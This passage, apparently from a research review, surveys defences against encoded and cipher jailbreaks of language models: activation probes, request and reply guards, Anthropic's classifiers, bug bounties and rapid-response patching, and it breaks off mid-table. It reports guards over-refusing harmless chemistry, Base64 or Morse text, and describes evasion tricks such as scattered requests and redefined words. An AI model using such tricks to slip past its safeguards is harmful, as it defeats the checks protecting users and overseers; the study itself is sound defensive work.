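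They report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of harmful cases caught against the share of harmless ones flagged at every threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose three harmful requests score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The harmful request scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 89 per cent. Random scores would give 50 per cent.

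| Cipher | "hello" becomes | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character codes | 104_101_108_108_111 | 61.3% | 98.0% |
| Reordering by Fibonacci numbers | lleho | 62.0% | 98.8% |
| Letter grid | 3214313134 | 61.5% | 97.1% |
| Swapping neighbouring letters | ehllo | 64.2% | 98.9% |
| Substitution alphabet | five letters from a shuffled alphabet | 61.5% | 98.7% |

The table covers the researchers' own probe design. The paper's abstract reports 98.85 per cent, which is close to the best result, while the average after fine-tuning was 98.3 per cent. Three other designs improved by similar amounts, so the gain does not depend on the details of the probe.

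Since the probe stayed the same, the change must have come from the model. Before fine-tuning, the model could not read the ciphers, and its activations contained little information that the probe could use. Once the model could read them, a probe trained on plaintext worked nearly as well on the ciphers as on plaintext, where its AUROC was 99.9 per cent. This is the best evidence so far that one probe could work across many encodings. It also means that a probe on the target model achieves safety-capability parity almost automatically, at least when the model learns a new cipher through light fine-tuning. The experiment does not show that a probe would still work on an entirely new model.

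Encoding preserves differences between requests, such as length, so the scores above 50 per cent before fine-tuning don't prove that the model partly understood the ciphers. In JailbreakBench, the set of matched requests used in several tests described earlier, length alone separates harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 65 per cent.

A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many harmful requests. Suppose the scores for harmful and harmless text both follow bell curves of the same width, and the operator accepts false alarms on 1 per cent of harmless text. The detector would then catch about 98 per cent of harmful requests at an AUROC of 99.9 per cent, about 82 per cent at 98.9 per cent, and about 64 per cent at 97.1 per cent. The real curves may have other shapes, so these figures are only illustrative.

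AUROC also ignores any shift that affects all encoded text equally, such as the addition of 3 in the earlier example. An operator who set the threshold on plaintext could therefore see far more false alarms or misses than the AUROC suggests. This might help explain why plaintext training did so much worse in CIFR, which measured accuracy at a chosen threshold, though the two studies differ in other ways, including model size and the layers probed. Before relying on a plaintext threshold, an operator should test it on harmless text in several encodings.

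### Meaning or phrasing

Probes can also fail on plaintext. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that were at least 98 per cent accurate on new prompts from the datasets used in training. The same kind of probe recognised between 0 and 30.5 per cent of harmful prompts from HarmBench, a dataset not used in training. Simple classifiers based on word counts did nearly as well as the probes on the original datasets, which suggested that the probes relied on wording.

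To check this, the researchers replaced the harmful part of each request and kept the rest, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Depending on the model and data, the probes correctly classified only 8 to 37 per cent of these harmless requests. When the researchers paraphrased these requests, accuracy rose to between 83 and 100 per cent. The probes also flagged 40 to 80 per cent of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to "kill" a Python process.

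A probe that reacts to phrasing rather than harm could still transfer well to encoded requests, because a model that decodes "How do I make bread?" recovers the phrasing along with the meaning. Good results on encoded text may therefore show only that the probe judges it as it would the plaintext, with the same mistakes. Like any other guard, a probe needs to be tested on matched harmless requests.

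He and colleagues tried to make their probe less sensitive to single frightening terms. It averages the scores within each stretch of 16 tokens, then takes the mean of the eight highest averages. This reduced false alarms but did not eliminate them. Every probe did worse than usual on 448 harmless prompts that used terms such as the names of dangerous diseases, for instance in crossword clues. Most also flagged a request for tips on a computer game about spreading a disease.

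Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that existing probe designs often failed on prompts much longer than those in training. They also found that handling several such differences between training and use required both a better design and more varied training data. For encodings, the equivalent would be to train the probe on harmful and harmless text in some encodings and test it on others.

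### Content not read and content not acted on

A guard that passes an encoded request may have failed to read it, or may have read it and still returned "safe". Its block rate is the same in both cases. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang and colleagues used probes to distinguish these cases in Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, applying them to the guards' own activations rather than a target model's.

For each guard, the researchers trained linear probes on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in plaintext. They then applied the probes unchanged to the same requests in each of the 19 encodings introduced at the start, and recorded the guard's verdict from the same run. They tried all 64 combinations of two token positions and 32 layers, and kept the best one. It was difficult to establish that a good score meant the guard had recovered the content.

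| Checks applied so far | Llama Guard 3: encodings that passed | WildGuard: encodings that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Better than shuffled labels | 17 of 19 | 12 of 19 |
| Also better than length could explain | 6 | 7 |
| Also clearly better than on unreadable encodings | 4 | 4 |
| Also tested on requests the probe had not seen | 3 | 4 |

In the first check, the researchers shuffled the labels "harmful" and "harmless" 200 times and recorded the best score over the 64 combinations each time. Most encodings passed, meaning that their scores with the true labels were higher than the shuffled scores. But the general-purpose model behind Llama Guard 3 could decode only 7 of the 19 encodings, and the one behind WildGuard only 5. If the guards were no better at decoding than these models, at least 10 of Llama Guard 3's 17 passes and 7 of WildGuard's 12 were false.

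Much of the apparent success came from length, since the harmful requests were longer on average. The researchers therefore repeated the shuffling only among requests of similar length, which left 6 and 7 encodings. Of these, they kept only the encodings on which the probes scored clearly higher than on encodings the underlying models could not decode at all. This eliminated the most striking result, in which a probe seemed to show that Llama Guard 3 had decoded 77 of 100 harmful requests written in one Caesar shift and still passed them, although its underlying model could not decode any of them.

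The last check was for memorisation, because a probe trained on a plaintext request can recognise the same request in another form without detecting harm in it. The researchers trained the probes on half the requests, tested them on encoded versions of the other half, and repeated this for 200 random splits. The highest AUROC fell from 98.5 to 84.5 per cent, and full-width letters no longer passed for Llama Guard 3. CIFR also kept its test and training requests separate, but it had no check for length or for ciphers that the model could not read.

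Look-alike letters, zero-width characters and reversed words passed every check for both guards. Combining marks also passed for WildGuard, but the researchers excluded them after the test with harmless plaintext described earlier. For the other three, the table shows how many of 100 harmful requests each guard let through, and how many of those the probe identified as harmful. The ranges cover 95 per cent of the random splits.

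| Encoding | Llama Guard 3: passed | Of these, readable by the probe | WildGuard: passed | Of these, readable by the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width characters | 17 | 8 (2 to 16) | 29 | 7 (2 to 14) |
| Look-alike letters | 8 | 3 (0 to 8) | 25 | 4 (0 to 10) |
| Reversed words | 35 | 5 (0 to 14) | 27 | 3 (0 to 8) |

Only the ranges for zero-width characters exclude zero, so Zhang and colleagues base their conclusion on that encoding. They treat the counts as minimums because a probe trained on fewer of the requests tends to miss content.

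Comparing these counts with zero may be too lenient, however, because the researchers set the probe's threshold so that it flagged a quarter of harmless requests in the same encoding. A probe that could not tell harmful requests from harmless ones would also flag about a quarter of the harmful ones, including about 4 of the 17 that Llama Guard 3 passed and 7 of the 29 that WildGuard passed. The probe flagged 8 of the requests that Llama Guard 3 passed, about twice as many as expected by chance, but 7 of those that WildGuard passed, which is no more than chance. The evidence that a guard represented harmful content internally but still passed it is therefore fairly good for Llama Guard 3 and weak for WildGuard.

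The guards' failures on the twelve byte encodings and ciphers remain unexplained. The guards blocked at most 2 of 100 harmful requests in any of these encodings, and none of the twelve passed all the checks. Zhang and colleagues call these cases "unmeasured" instead of concluding that the guards didn't read them, since the content could be present in their activations in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Still, the guards probably failed to read most of them, because the underlying models decode them poorly.

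The researchers also looked for requests that a guard blocked without decoding, which would suggest that it reacts to the appearance of an encoding. In the encodings that passed every check, they found at most 1 such request in 100. But this count came from a probe trained on the same requests in plaintext, with a lenient threshold. With new requests and a stricter threshold, the count rose to between 7 and 26 in 100, although a stricter threshold also makes the probe miss more content that the guard did decode.

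### Different remedies for the two failures

A guard that cannot read an encoding cannot tell harmful text from harmless text in it, so more training on labelling text as harmful or harmless will not help. The guard needs a decoder in front of it or a more capable underlying model. An experiment by He and colleagues suggests a third option, teaching the guard to read the cipher using harmless text before training it to label text. They tried this only on a general-purpose model, and a guard may respond differently.

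If the guard's activations already contain the harmful content, a decoder helps less. The guard needs more training on verdicts, with both harmful and harmless examples in that encoding so that it doesn't learn to block the format. This training could fix roughly half of Llama Guard 3's 17 misses on zero-width characters, though deleting those characters would be easier. Checking the activations is more valuable for encodings that no simple program can undo.

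A defender could also block a request whenever either the guard or the probe flags it. With Llama Guard 3 and at the study's threshold, this would stop about 8 more of every 100 harmful requests encoded in zero-width characters, but the probe would also flag 25 of every 100 harmless ones. A higher threshold would reduce both numbers.

Zhang and colleagues propose removing the probe's direction from the guard's activations and checking whether the verdict changes, to test whether the guard could have used the content the probe found. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) have already run a related test on target models. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, they found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction tended to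 produce refusals without changing the models' judgement of harm.

A target model can therefore represent a request as harmful internally and still answer it. *HARC* (2026) found that the harmfulness and refusal directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and suggests that some attacks exploit this gap by suppressing refusal while the signal of harm remains. It proposes fine-tuning that ties the two directions together, so that the harm signal leads more reliably to refusal.

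## Screening the reply as well as the request

A guard that reads replies does not have to decode an encoded request if the reply is in plain language. How much it adds to a guard that reads requests therefore depends on whether the request, the reply or both are encoded.

### Four combinations of request and reply

The table shows what three kinds of guard can judge, assuming that all of them handle plain English well.

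| Request | Reply | Guard on requests | Guard on replies | Guard on both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Encoded | Plain | Only if it can decode the request | Yes | Yes, from the reply |
| Plain | Encoded | Yes | Only if it can decode the reply | Yes, from the request |
| Encoded | Encoded | Only if it can decode the request | Only if it can decode the reply | Only if it can decode at least one |

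If a user asks in Base64 how to bake bread and the model answers with an English recipe, the guard on replies can read the recipe. If the user asks in English for a recipe in Base64, the request is easier to screen than the reply. Two separate guards, one on requests and one on replies, cover the first three rows just as well as a single guard that sees both texts together.

The joint guard has an advantage in the last row, because the request may explain how to decode the reply. It also helps when the reply consists of ordinary words that the user has redefined. If the request says that "sand" means flour and "gravel" means yeast, the reply "mix the sand with a spoonful of gravel" looks like building advice to a guard that never sees the request. A guard also needs the request to judge very short replies, such as "Yes, the second one."

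The equation for a general defence shows why a guard on plain replies comes close to being one. Let M(x) be the target model's reply to a request x. If the model gives the same reply however the user encodes the request, then M(f(x)) = M(x), and so

V(M(f(x))) = V(M(x))

for every encoding f, including any that nobody has invented yet. Real replies vary a little, and a model that decodes badly may give a worse answer, but a garbled answer is also less use to an attacker.

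In August 2026, SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) and Townsend's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (2026) reported that Grok and Gemini had decrypted hidden instructions that their input checks had let through. Decryption leaves plaintext somewhere in the system, perhaps in a tool's output, the model's reasoning or the reply. An operator can run a guard on each of these, treating a decryption tool's output like a new user message.

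### The same filters on requests and replies

Xin and colleagues measured how much checking replies adds to checking requests. They ran ten kinds of attack on seven target models, using 417 harmful requests, and tested six filters. They concluded that nearly every kind of attack could be detected by at least one filter.

One of the attacks scrambles the request inside a programming task, so it is the closest to the encodings discussed here. The table gives the results with GPT-4o as the target. The last column comes from a separate test on harmless plaintext requests, matched by topic to the harmful ones.

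| Filter | Scrambled requests flagged | Replies flagged | Neither flagged | Harmless plaintext flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 10% | 59% | 41% | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 39% | 85% | 13% | 6% |
| o3, a reasoning model | 97% | 95% | 2% | 14% |
| InjecGuard | 100% | 51% | 0% | 6% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 38% | 0% | 100% |

OpenAI's moderation service and Llama Guard caught far more when checking the reply than when checking the request. The moderation service caught 59 per cent by checking the reply alone, and checking the request as well did not raise that figure. For Llama Guard, adding the request check raised the total only from 85 to 87 per cent.

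The perfect scores on requests are much less impressive. PromptGuard also flagged every harmless request. InjecGuard flagged all of the scrambled harmful requests but only 47 per cent of those in plaintext, so it probably reacted to the scrambling. The sixth filter, GradSafe, reads only requests and caught none of the scrambled ones.

o3 did well on both sides, perhaps because it could reason its way through the scrambling. It took about 7 seconds and one US cent per conversation, whereas Llama Guard took 0.03 seconds. It also flagged more than twice as many harmless requests.

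The "neither flagged" column overstates how many attacks would succeed, because it includes attempts that GPT-4o refused or answered uselessly. Without filters, the attack worked on 71 per cent of requests and failed on 29 per cent. If all the failures were among the 41 per cent that the moderation service let through, only 12 per cent of requests would have got a harmful answer through to the user. The true figure lies between 12 and 41 per cent.

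"At least one filter" is also a generous standard, since an operator who ran all six would have to deal with false alarms from all of them. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the test cannot show whether a filter recovered the content or reacted to the attack's form. That doubt matters less for unencoded replies, where the filter can read the content directly.

### From written rules to trained guards

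Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers to stop people from getting detailed help with weapons of mass destruction. Sharma, Tong and colleagues describe the January 2025 version, which has one classifier that screens requests and another that screens replies. They trained both on artificial data in four steps.

1. They wrote a "constitution", which lists harmful and harmless topics in ordinary language. In the version for chemical weapons, purifying restricted chemicals is harmful and explaining school chemistry is harmless.
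2. A language model without safety training wrote requests on these topics and replies to them. Another model removed any accidental refusals.
3. They transformed the texts while keeping the meaning, for example by translating them, paraphrasing them or applying known disguises. They also combined these transformations.
4. They fine-tuned language models to classify the results, adding harmless text from other sources to reduce false alarms.

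The harmless list includes crimes such as counterfeiting money, because the guards were meant to catch only chemical weapons. Adding the harmless examples generated from this list improved the guards' ability to stop attacks by over 40 per cent. The examples help because a guard that is bad at recognising harmless text needs a more lenient threshold to keep false alarms down, and so misses more attacks.

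The reply guard has to work while the user is reading the reply. After every token, it estimates the probability that the full reply will be harmful, and the system stops the reply once this estimate passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.6 and estimates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.3, the system would stop the reply at the third token, even though the fourth estimate would have been lower.

The training takes this into account. Let z_t be the guard's raw score after token t, and let σ turn it into a probability, as in a linear probe. The prediction used in training is

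p_t = (1 − ω) × σ(z_t) + ω × max_{τ ≤ t} σ(z_τ),

where ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. At first the guard learns from its estimate at each token, which keeps training stable. By the end it learns from the highest estimate so far, because the system cannot take back a decision to stop. In the example, the prediction at the fourth token would be 0.3 with ω = 0, 0.5 with ω = 0.5 and 0.7 with ω = 1.

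A reply guard could still stop a reply too late. Sharma and colleagues tested this by cutting off 10,000 replies to attacks at the point where the guard would have stopped each one. In 117 of them, the user would already have seen harmful information.

### Attacks, refusals and computing cost

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype of the system and offered up to $15,000 for a "universal" method, one that worked on all ten test questions about dangerous weapons. About 183 actively took part and spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total. They knew how the system was built, and most could revise a submission once after learning which of their answers had counted.

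An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. None of the 113 reports met this standard on all ten questions. A stricter test required about as much detail as an unguarded model gives, and nobody passed it on more than six questions, even across several reports. Participants tried encodings and text in images, among other methods, but the best reports relied mostly on innocent-sounding rewording and on very long answers that scored well with the automatic grader.

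The prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, so no company could have offered it to the public. A comparison on a sample of the participants' prompts better shows what each part contributed. Attacks succeeded 16 per cent of the time on a model without safety training and 14 per cent with it. Adding the request guard reduced the rate to 2 per cent, and adding the reply guard as well reduced it to 0.5 per cent. Rates were low even without guards, probably because many participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the system.

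Sharma and colleagues then trained smaller guards with more examples of harmless topics. The system blocked 95 per cent of automated attacks about chemical weapons, compared with 14 per cent for the target model alone. The guards raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, but chemists would be affected more. The model alone refused 3.6 per cent of users' chemistry questions, and the guards blocked a further 3.4 per cent. They also flagged 26 per cent of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and 1.5 per cent of those in an easier test. Larger guards generally made fewer of these mistakes.

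The two guards added an estimated 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model, nearly all of it from reading requests. In the sample used for the estimate, the average request had about 19,300 tokens, including earlier conversation and documents, and the average reply had about 600. Each guard's cost was roughly proportional to the tokens it read, so the reply guard accounted for about 3 per cent of the added cost, or less than 1 per cent of the cost of running the model. This figure leaves out the cost of generating replies that the guard then discards.

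### How far training on transformed text generalises

Each transformation in the training data is a tailored case, but Sharma and colleagues also have evidence that the guards generalise. Their automated test used 5,681 attacks whose disguises did not appear in training. Training on more kinds of transformation generally improved the guards. When they had earlier tried fine-tuning a target model on successful attacks, the defence generalised less reliably, for instance from ordinary text to code.

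The reply guard did better on the unfamiliar disguises than on the familiar ones. The researchers explain that although the disguises were new, the replies were not necessarily unlike those in training. The new disguises also tended to make the target model write worse answers, which probably looked more suspicious. Some of the system's success on new disguises therefore comes from the reply guard, which does not have to recognise the disguise.

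The test is weaker evidence that the request guard can read new encodings. It also disguised requests through translation and rewording, and the headline result does not separate these from ciphers. A test that holds out particular transformations is also easier to pass than one that holds out all ciphers.

The request guard is instructed to flag any text it cannot understand and every conversation in which a user tries to teach the model a cipher or a new language, whatever the content. It can therefore flag a new cipher without decoding it. The instructions also cover harmless conversations, such as one in which a parent teaches the model a secret alphabet for a child's treasure hunt.

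The request guard has to stop a user and the model from agreeing on a private code, because the reply guard may be unable to read what follows. In effect, the system combines a general check on plain replies with a ban on coded conversation.

### Judging the reply together with the request

Later tests exposed two weaknesses in the separate guards. Attackers could scatter pieces of a request through a long harmless text, or have the model disguise its reply in a way that could be understood only with the request. In Anthropic's example, the reply refers to a chemical as a food flavouring. Base64 is less of a problem, since a guard that can decode it can read the reply without seeing the request.

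These disguises also make the model less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two of them to Claude Opus 4 on a science test, its accuracy fell from 74 per cent to 49 per cent with one and 32 per cent with the other. An attacker may therefore get a worse answer, but the difference between the two suggests that someone could find a disguise that lowers accuracy less.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the separate guards for requests and replies with one joint guard. They hoped the pieces of a scattered request would be easier to spot once the model began to put them together. The joint guard used 50% more compute than the old pair, so they next looked for ways to run it on less traffic.

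The table compares four systems. A serious weakness is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| System | Computing cost | Serious weaknesses found | Weaknesses per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guards | 100% | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One guard on the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small guard, then a larger one | 28% | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
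| Probe, then a probe and a guard | 3.5% | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The numbers of weaknesses are small, so the difference between the first two systems could be due to chance. If they were equally strong, the single guard would still have had two or fewer of their 15 weaknesses about a quarter of the time, given how many attempts each received. Pooling the three systems that read the whole exchange gives stronger evidence. They had 8 weaknesses in about 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate guards, a difference that chance would produce slightly less than one time in 20. But this calculation treats every attempt as independent, and the target models, questions and rewards also changed between tests.

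The table also shows that the rebuilt separate guards refused only 0.073 per cent, so joint reading was not the main reason refusals fell from the 0.38 per cent that Sharma and colleagues reported.

### Combining a probe with a larger guard

In the third system in the table, the small guard used a third as much compute as the larger one for the same traffic, and passed on about 10 per cent of that traffic. The larger guard therefore used 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 times as much compute as the small one overall, so the small guard accounted for 1/1.3, or about 77 per cent, of the total.

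Cunningham and colleagues reduced the computation in the first stage further by using a linear probe that reads every layer of the target model. They estimate that such a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token on one mid-sized open model, roughly 20,000 times fewer than the 8 billion or so that even a small separate guard needs.

The probe sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a guard based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines their raw scores:

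z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_guard.

If the probe's score is 2 and the guard's is −3, the combined score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25. A strongly negative guard score can therefore cancel a false alarm from the probe. The combination works well because the probe's and guard's errors are more independent than those of two separate guards. On its own, however, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate guards did.

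The final system uses 3.5 per cent as much compute as the separate guards. If those guards added about 24 per cent to the compute needed to run the model, as the 2025 version did, the new system adds less than 1 per cent. Its refusal rate comes from a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on this system, nobody found a method that got it to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. That is a strong result, but participants in the same reward programme had also found no universal method against the version with two guards and no probe. Experts outside the programme later found one, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

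Neither paper's refusal figures include a matched set of harmless encoded conversations. Cunningham and colleagues expected reading the request and reply together to help partly because reassembled requests often look like the ciphers that the guard has learned to block. The guard might therefore also block an encoded cake recipe.

### Measured results for 2026 models

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's activations to detect cyber abuse. In OpenAI's tests of attacks on its cybersecurity safeguards, GPT-6 Astra itself refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share left for other safeguards to catch fell from 41 to 8.5 per cent. These are overall rates, and Astra may not have improved by the same amount on requests encoded in Base64 or ciphers.

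Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the guards on Claude Fable 5.1 because the model had become better at cyber tasks. These guards raise fewer false alarms than those on Fable 5 did at launch, but they are still more likely to be triggered than those on Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic expects them to keep blocking some harmless work.

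## Patching a defence after a new encoding appears

No defence described so far blocks every encoding, so an operator also needs a way to repair the system after an attack succeeds. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed relying on such repairs instead of seeking a defence that never fails. They pointed out that attackers had publicly broken even strong defences within hours of release, and argued that companies should learn to notice each new kind of attack early and block it quickly. This is the best argument for tailored defences, because a list of known encodings does not have to be complete if the operator can extend it before anyone does much harm.

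### From one attack to a patch

Character codes turn "Hello" into "72 101 108 108 111". If an operator discovers that a harmful request written this way has succeeded, rapid response has four steps.

1. The operator confirms that the reply was harmful. Peng and colleagues assume that this is possible after the user has received the reply, but not in time to stop it.
2. A language model summarises how the attack works and writes similar attacks on other harmful subjects. The researchers call this proliferation, and made 1,000 attempts for each kind of attack.
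3. The operator updates the defence using these examples and a set of harmless prompts.
4. The operator measures how many new attacks still succeed and how many harmless prompts the system now refuses.

For encodings, the first step is easier than live screening because an operator doesn't have to check stored conversations immediately. Trying every combination of up to three layers of encoding is far too slow for live messages, but an operator could do it for a few suspicious conversations.

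With the best update method, attacks succeeded about 12 per cent of the time without the generated examples and 1.3 per cent with them. The gain came from the variety of the training data rather than its quantity, which the researchers kept constant by repeating the observed attacks.

However, their generator was unreliable with ciphers. In one published failure, text written in character codes decoded to a stray label followed by a muddled version of the intended question. A short program would avoid this problem because it can encode any list of requests exactly. It can also encode harmless requests, which are just as necessary for the update.

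### Five ways to update the defence

Peng and colleagues compared five methods of turning the examples into a patch.

| Method | What the patch does | How it performed |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | Blocks any prompt that matches a search pattern written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Strong on observed attacks, weaker on variants |
| Guard fine-tuning | Trains Llama Guard 2 further on attacks and harmless prompts | Best on both |
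| Embedding | Classifies prompts by a list of numbers that represents their meaning | Weaker on variants |
| Guard with examples | Shows the guard the five known attacks most similar to each new prompt | Lost less on variants than patterns or embedding |
| Defence prompt | Adds a safety reminder to the user's prompt | Sometimes better on variants than on observed attacks |

Claude gets up to five tries to write a text pattern for each attack. A try fails if the pattern is invalid, runs too slowly, misses the attack, or matches any prompt on a list of harmless ones. For character codes, a pattern might look for five or more consecutive two- or three-digit numbers. This would match the encoded "Hello", but also a patient's blood-pressure readings.

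The system keeps every successful pattern, and there could be several thousand. If each of 5,000 patterns wrongly matched one harmless prompt in 100,000, and their errors were independent, together they would block about 5 per cent of harmless prompts. Peng and colleagues judged the actual increase in refusals acceptable for all five methods, so the patterns probably had fewer errors or wrongly matched many of the same prompts.

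To fine-tune the guard, they trained it once on 5,000 to 6,000 attacks and an equal number of harmless prompts. They then adjusted its threshold so that the system refused as many prompts in the training data as before. A company could retrain the target model instead, but a small guard is quicker to change.

None of the five methods includes a decoder. For character codes, the obvious patch would be to add one to the preprocessing so that the guard could judge harmless messages by their content. The methods in the table are more useful when nobody can write an exact decoder, or as a stopgap until someone does.

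### Results on observed and unseen encodings

The benchmark, from November 2024, used six kinds of attack on GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each protected by Llama Guard 2. One kind used ciphers, and the others included misleading instructions and conversations that gradually move towards a forbidden subject. The researchers gave each method a few successful attacks of each kind, then tested it on requests it had not seen.

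After one example of each kind of attack, guard fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate by an average of 99.6 per cent on the same kinds of attack and 93.6 per cent on unseen variants. These are relative reductions, so a success rate of 50 per cent would fall to 0.2 per cent in the first case and 3.2 per cent in the second.

Two of the variants tested encodings. The cipher attacks used to build the patch were in a Caesar cipher or character codes, while their variant was in Morse code. The variant of the gradual conversations put every user message in leetspeak or Base64.

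The averages show that the patch worked well on the observed ciphers, but they are weaker evidence that it worked on Morse code. Suppose all six kinds of attack had the same success rate before the patch, and every attack that still succeeded afterwards was a cipher attack. The success rate for Caesar and character codes would then be 6 × 0.4 = 2.4 per cent of its original value, but for Morse code it would be 6 × 6.4, or about 38 per cent. A patch could therefore miss many Morse messages and still achieve the reported average.

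Text patterns also did well on observed attacks, reducing their success more than 15-fold after one example of each, but they lost much more of their effect on variants than guard fine-tuning did. This may be because patterns match specific characters, which can change with the encoding. For example, a pattern for groups of digits cannot match the dots and dashes of Morse code, and a pattern that looks for "wkh" ("the" under a Caesar shift of three) would miss "aol" (the same word under a shift of seven).

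The fine-tuned guard may have done better because it learned to treat any strange-looking text as an attack. That rule would carry over from character codes to Morse, but it would also block a radio amateur's harmless Morse.

The test of harmless traffic could not detect this because it used WildChat, a collection of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and had no separate set of harmless encoded messages. Peng and colleagues also note that Llama Guard 2 had probably not been trained on WildChat before, so some of its good results on harmless prompts may come from adapting to that collection.

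### Updating a guard in seconds

Rapid response needs someone to notice the attack first. The team that built DecipherGuard tried to automate this step. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, trained a small guard based on GPT-2 to classify prompts and also to flag those unlike its training data. The second task uses the Mahalanobis distance,

d(x) = √[(f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)],

where f(x) is a list of activations for prompt x, μ is the average for a class of training prompts, and Σ describes how much the activations vary. With a single activation, this is just the distance from the average in standard deviations. If the average were 10 and the standard deviation 2, a prompt at 17 would have a distance of 3.5. The system calculates the distance to the safe and unsafe classes and flags the prompt if even the smaller one exceeds a threshold.

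The detector flagged 992 of 1,050 prompts disguised in ten ways, including Base64, a Caesar cipher and translation into Zulu, so it is fairly general. Its reported precision of 96.8 per cent implies that it also flagged about 33 of 954 prompts in ordinary language. The update that follows is tailored to whatever the detector finds.

The researchers then updated the guard on one flagged attack at a time. It reached its best block rate after a median of two updates, although some disguises took up to 38. Each update took 0.6 seconds, so 38 would take about 23 seconds. The guard learned Base64 and Zulu most slowly. When the researchers updated a single guard on all ten disguises in turn, it blocked every held-out attack. A version that stopped training early blocked 86 per cent of the attacks in Base64, 92 per cent in Zulu and 100 per cent in the Caesar cipher.

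This guard has only 137 million weights and was trained on about 50 examples, so, like DecipherGuard's, it probably learned to block anything that looks like Base64. Its performance on ordinary prompts barely changed, but all of those prompts were in plain language.

The experiment also updated the guard only on attacks. In deployment, if the system mistook a programmer's harmless Base64 for an attack, the update would train the guard to block other programmers. A person or a stronger model would have to label the flagged prompts before each update, which takes longer than 0.6 seconds.

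### How companies find and fix weaknesses

In 2025 Anthropic reported that it had developed several rapid response options with different trade-offs. It also paid outsiders to report attacks and hired firms to watch public forums and black markets for new ones. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes rewards for breaking guards that Anthropic had not yet deployed publicly, so that it could fix them first.

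Paying for reports of jailbreaks can be cheap. In one public challenge, 339 people held more than 300,000 chats with a guarded model, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic paid four teams, one of which had found a universal jailbreak, a total of $55,000, or about 18 cents per chat.

*Rapid Poison* reports that attackers can corrupt the training examples generated during an update, so the update process also needs protection. Using a program to encode a fixed list of requests would give attackers less influence over these examples than asking a language model to imitate an attacker's text.

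Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a real patch in unusual detail, though the patch was not for an encoding. The company released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for all users. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and restored access on 1 July.

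The government's order caused the 19-day suspension, so its length is little evidence of how long a classifier takes to train. The suspension does show that a discovered weakness can have consequences far beyond the engineering work of fixing it. The patch also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Companies can loosen a guard later, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology guards, which now block far fewer harmless requests than at launch.

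Anthropic found in tests that less capable models could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5 had in Amazon's report, so the bypass gave attackers little. To help decide which weaknesses need urgent action, Anthropic drafted a scale from 0 to 4. The level depends on how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. If the gain over existing tools is zero, the level is zero whatever the other scores. A Base64 attack would be very easy to find and use, but it would rate above zero only if it gave attackers something that other tools could not.

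### When patching is cheaper than a general defence

A simple model can compare the two approaches. Let n be the number of new encodings that attackers exploit each year, h the harm per day from each, T the number of days until a patch takes effect, and p the cost of the patch, including the harmless requests it blocks. The yearly cost of relying on patches is

n × (hT + p).

A general defence has a standing cost s for computing and over-refusal. It also misses a share m of new encodings, which then need patches anyway, so its yearly cost is

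s + m × n × (hT + p).

The general defence is cheaper when

(1 − m) × n × (hT + p) > s.

Anthropic's guards provide realistic values for part of s. The first generation needed about 23 per cent more computing and refused 0.38 per cent of traffic. The system that Cunningham and colleagues built needed less than 1 per cent more computing and refused 0.05 per cent of traffic.

The remaining figures are illustrative and assume a service that handles a billion messages a year, spends $10 million running its model and values each wrongful refusal at 10 cents. The older guards cost $2.3 million in computing and $380,000 in refusals, or $2.68 million a year. The newer ones cost about $100,000 and $50,000, or $150,000 in total. In the base case, attackers exploit ten new encodings a year, each causes $10,000 of harm a day for five days, each patch costs $20,000, and the general defence misses 30 per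 cent of new encodings.

| Case | Patching and harm avoided | Standing cost | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
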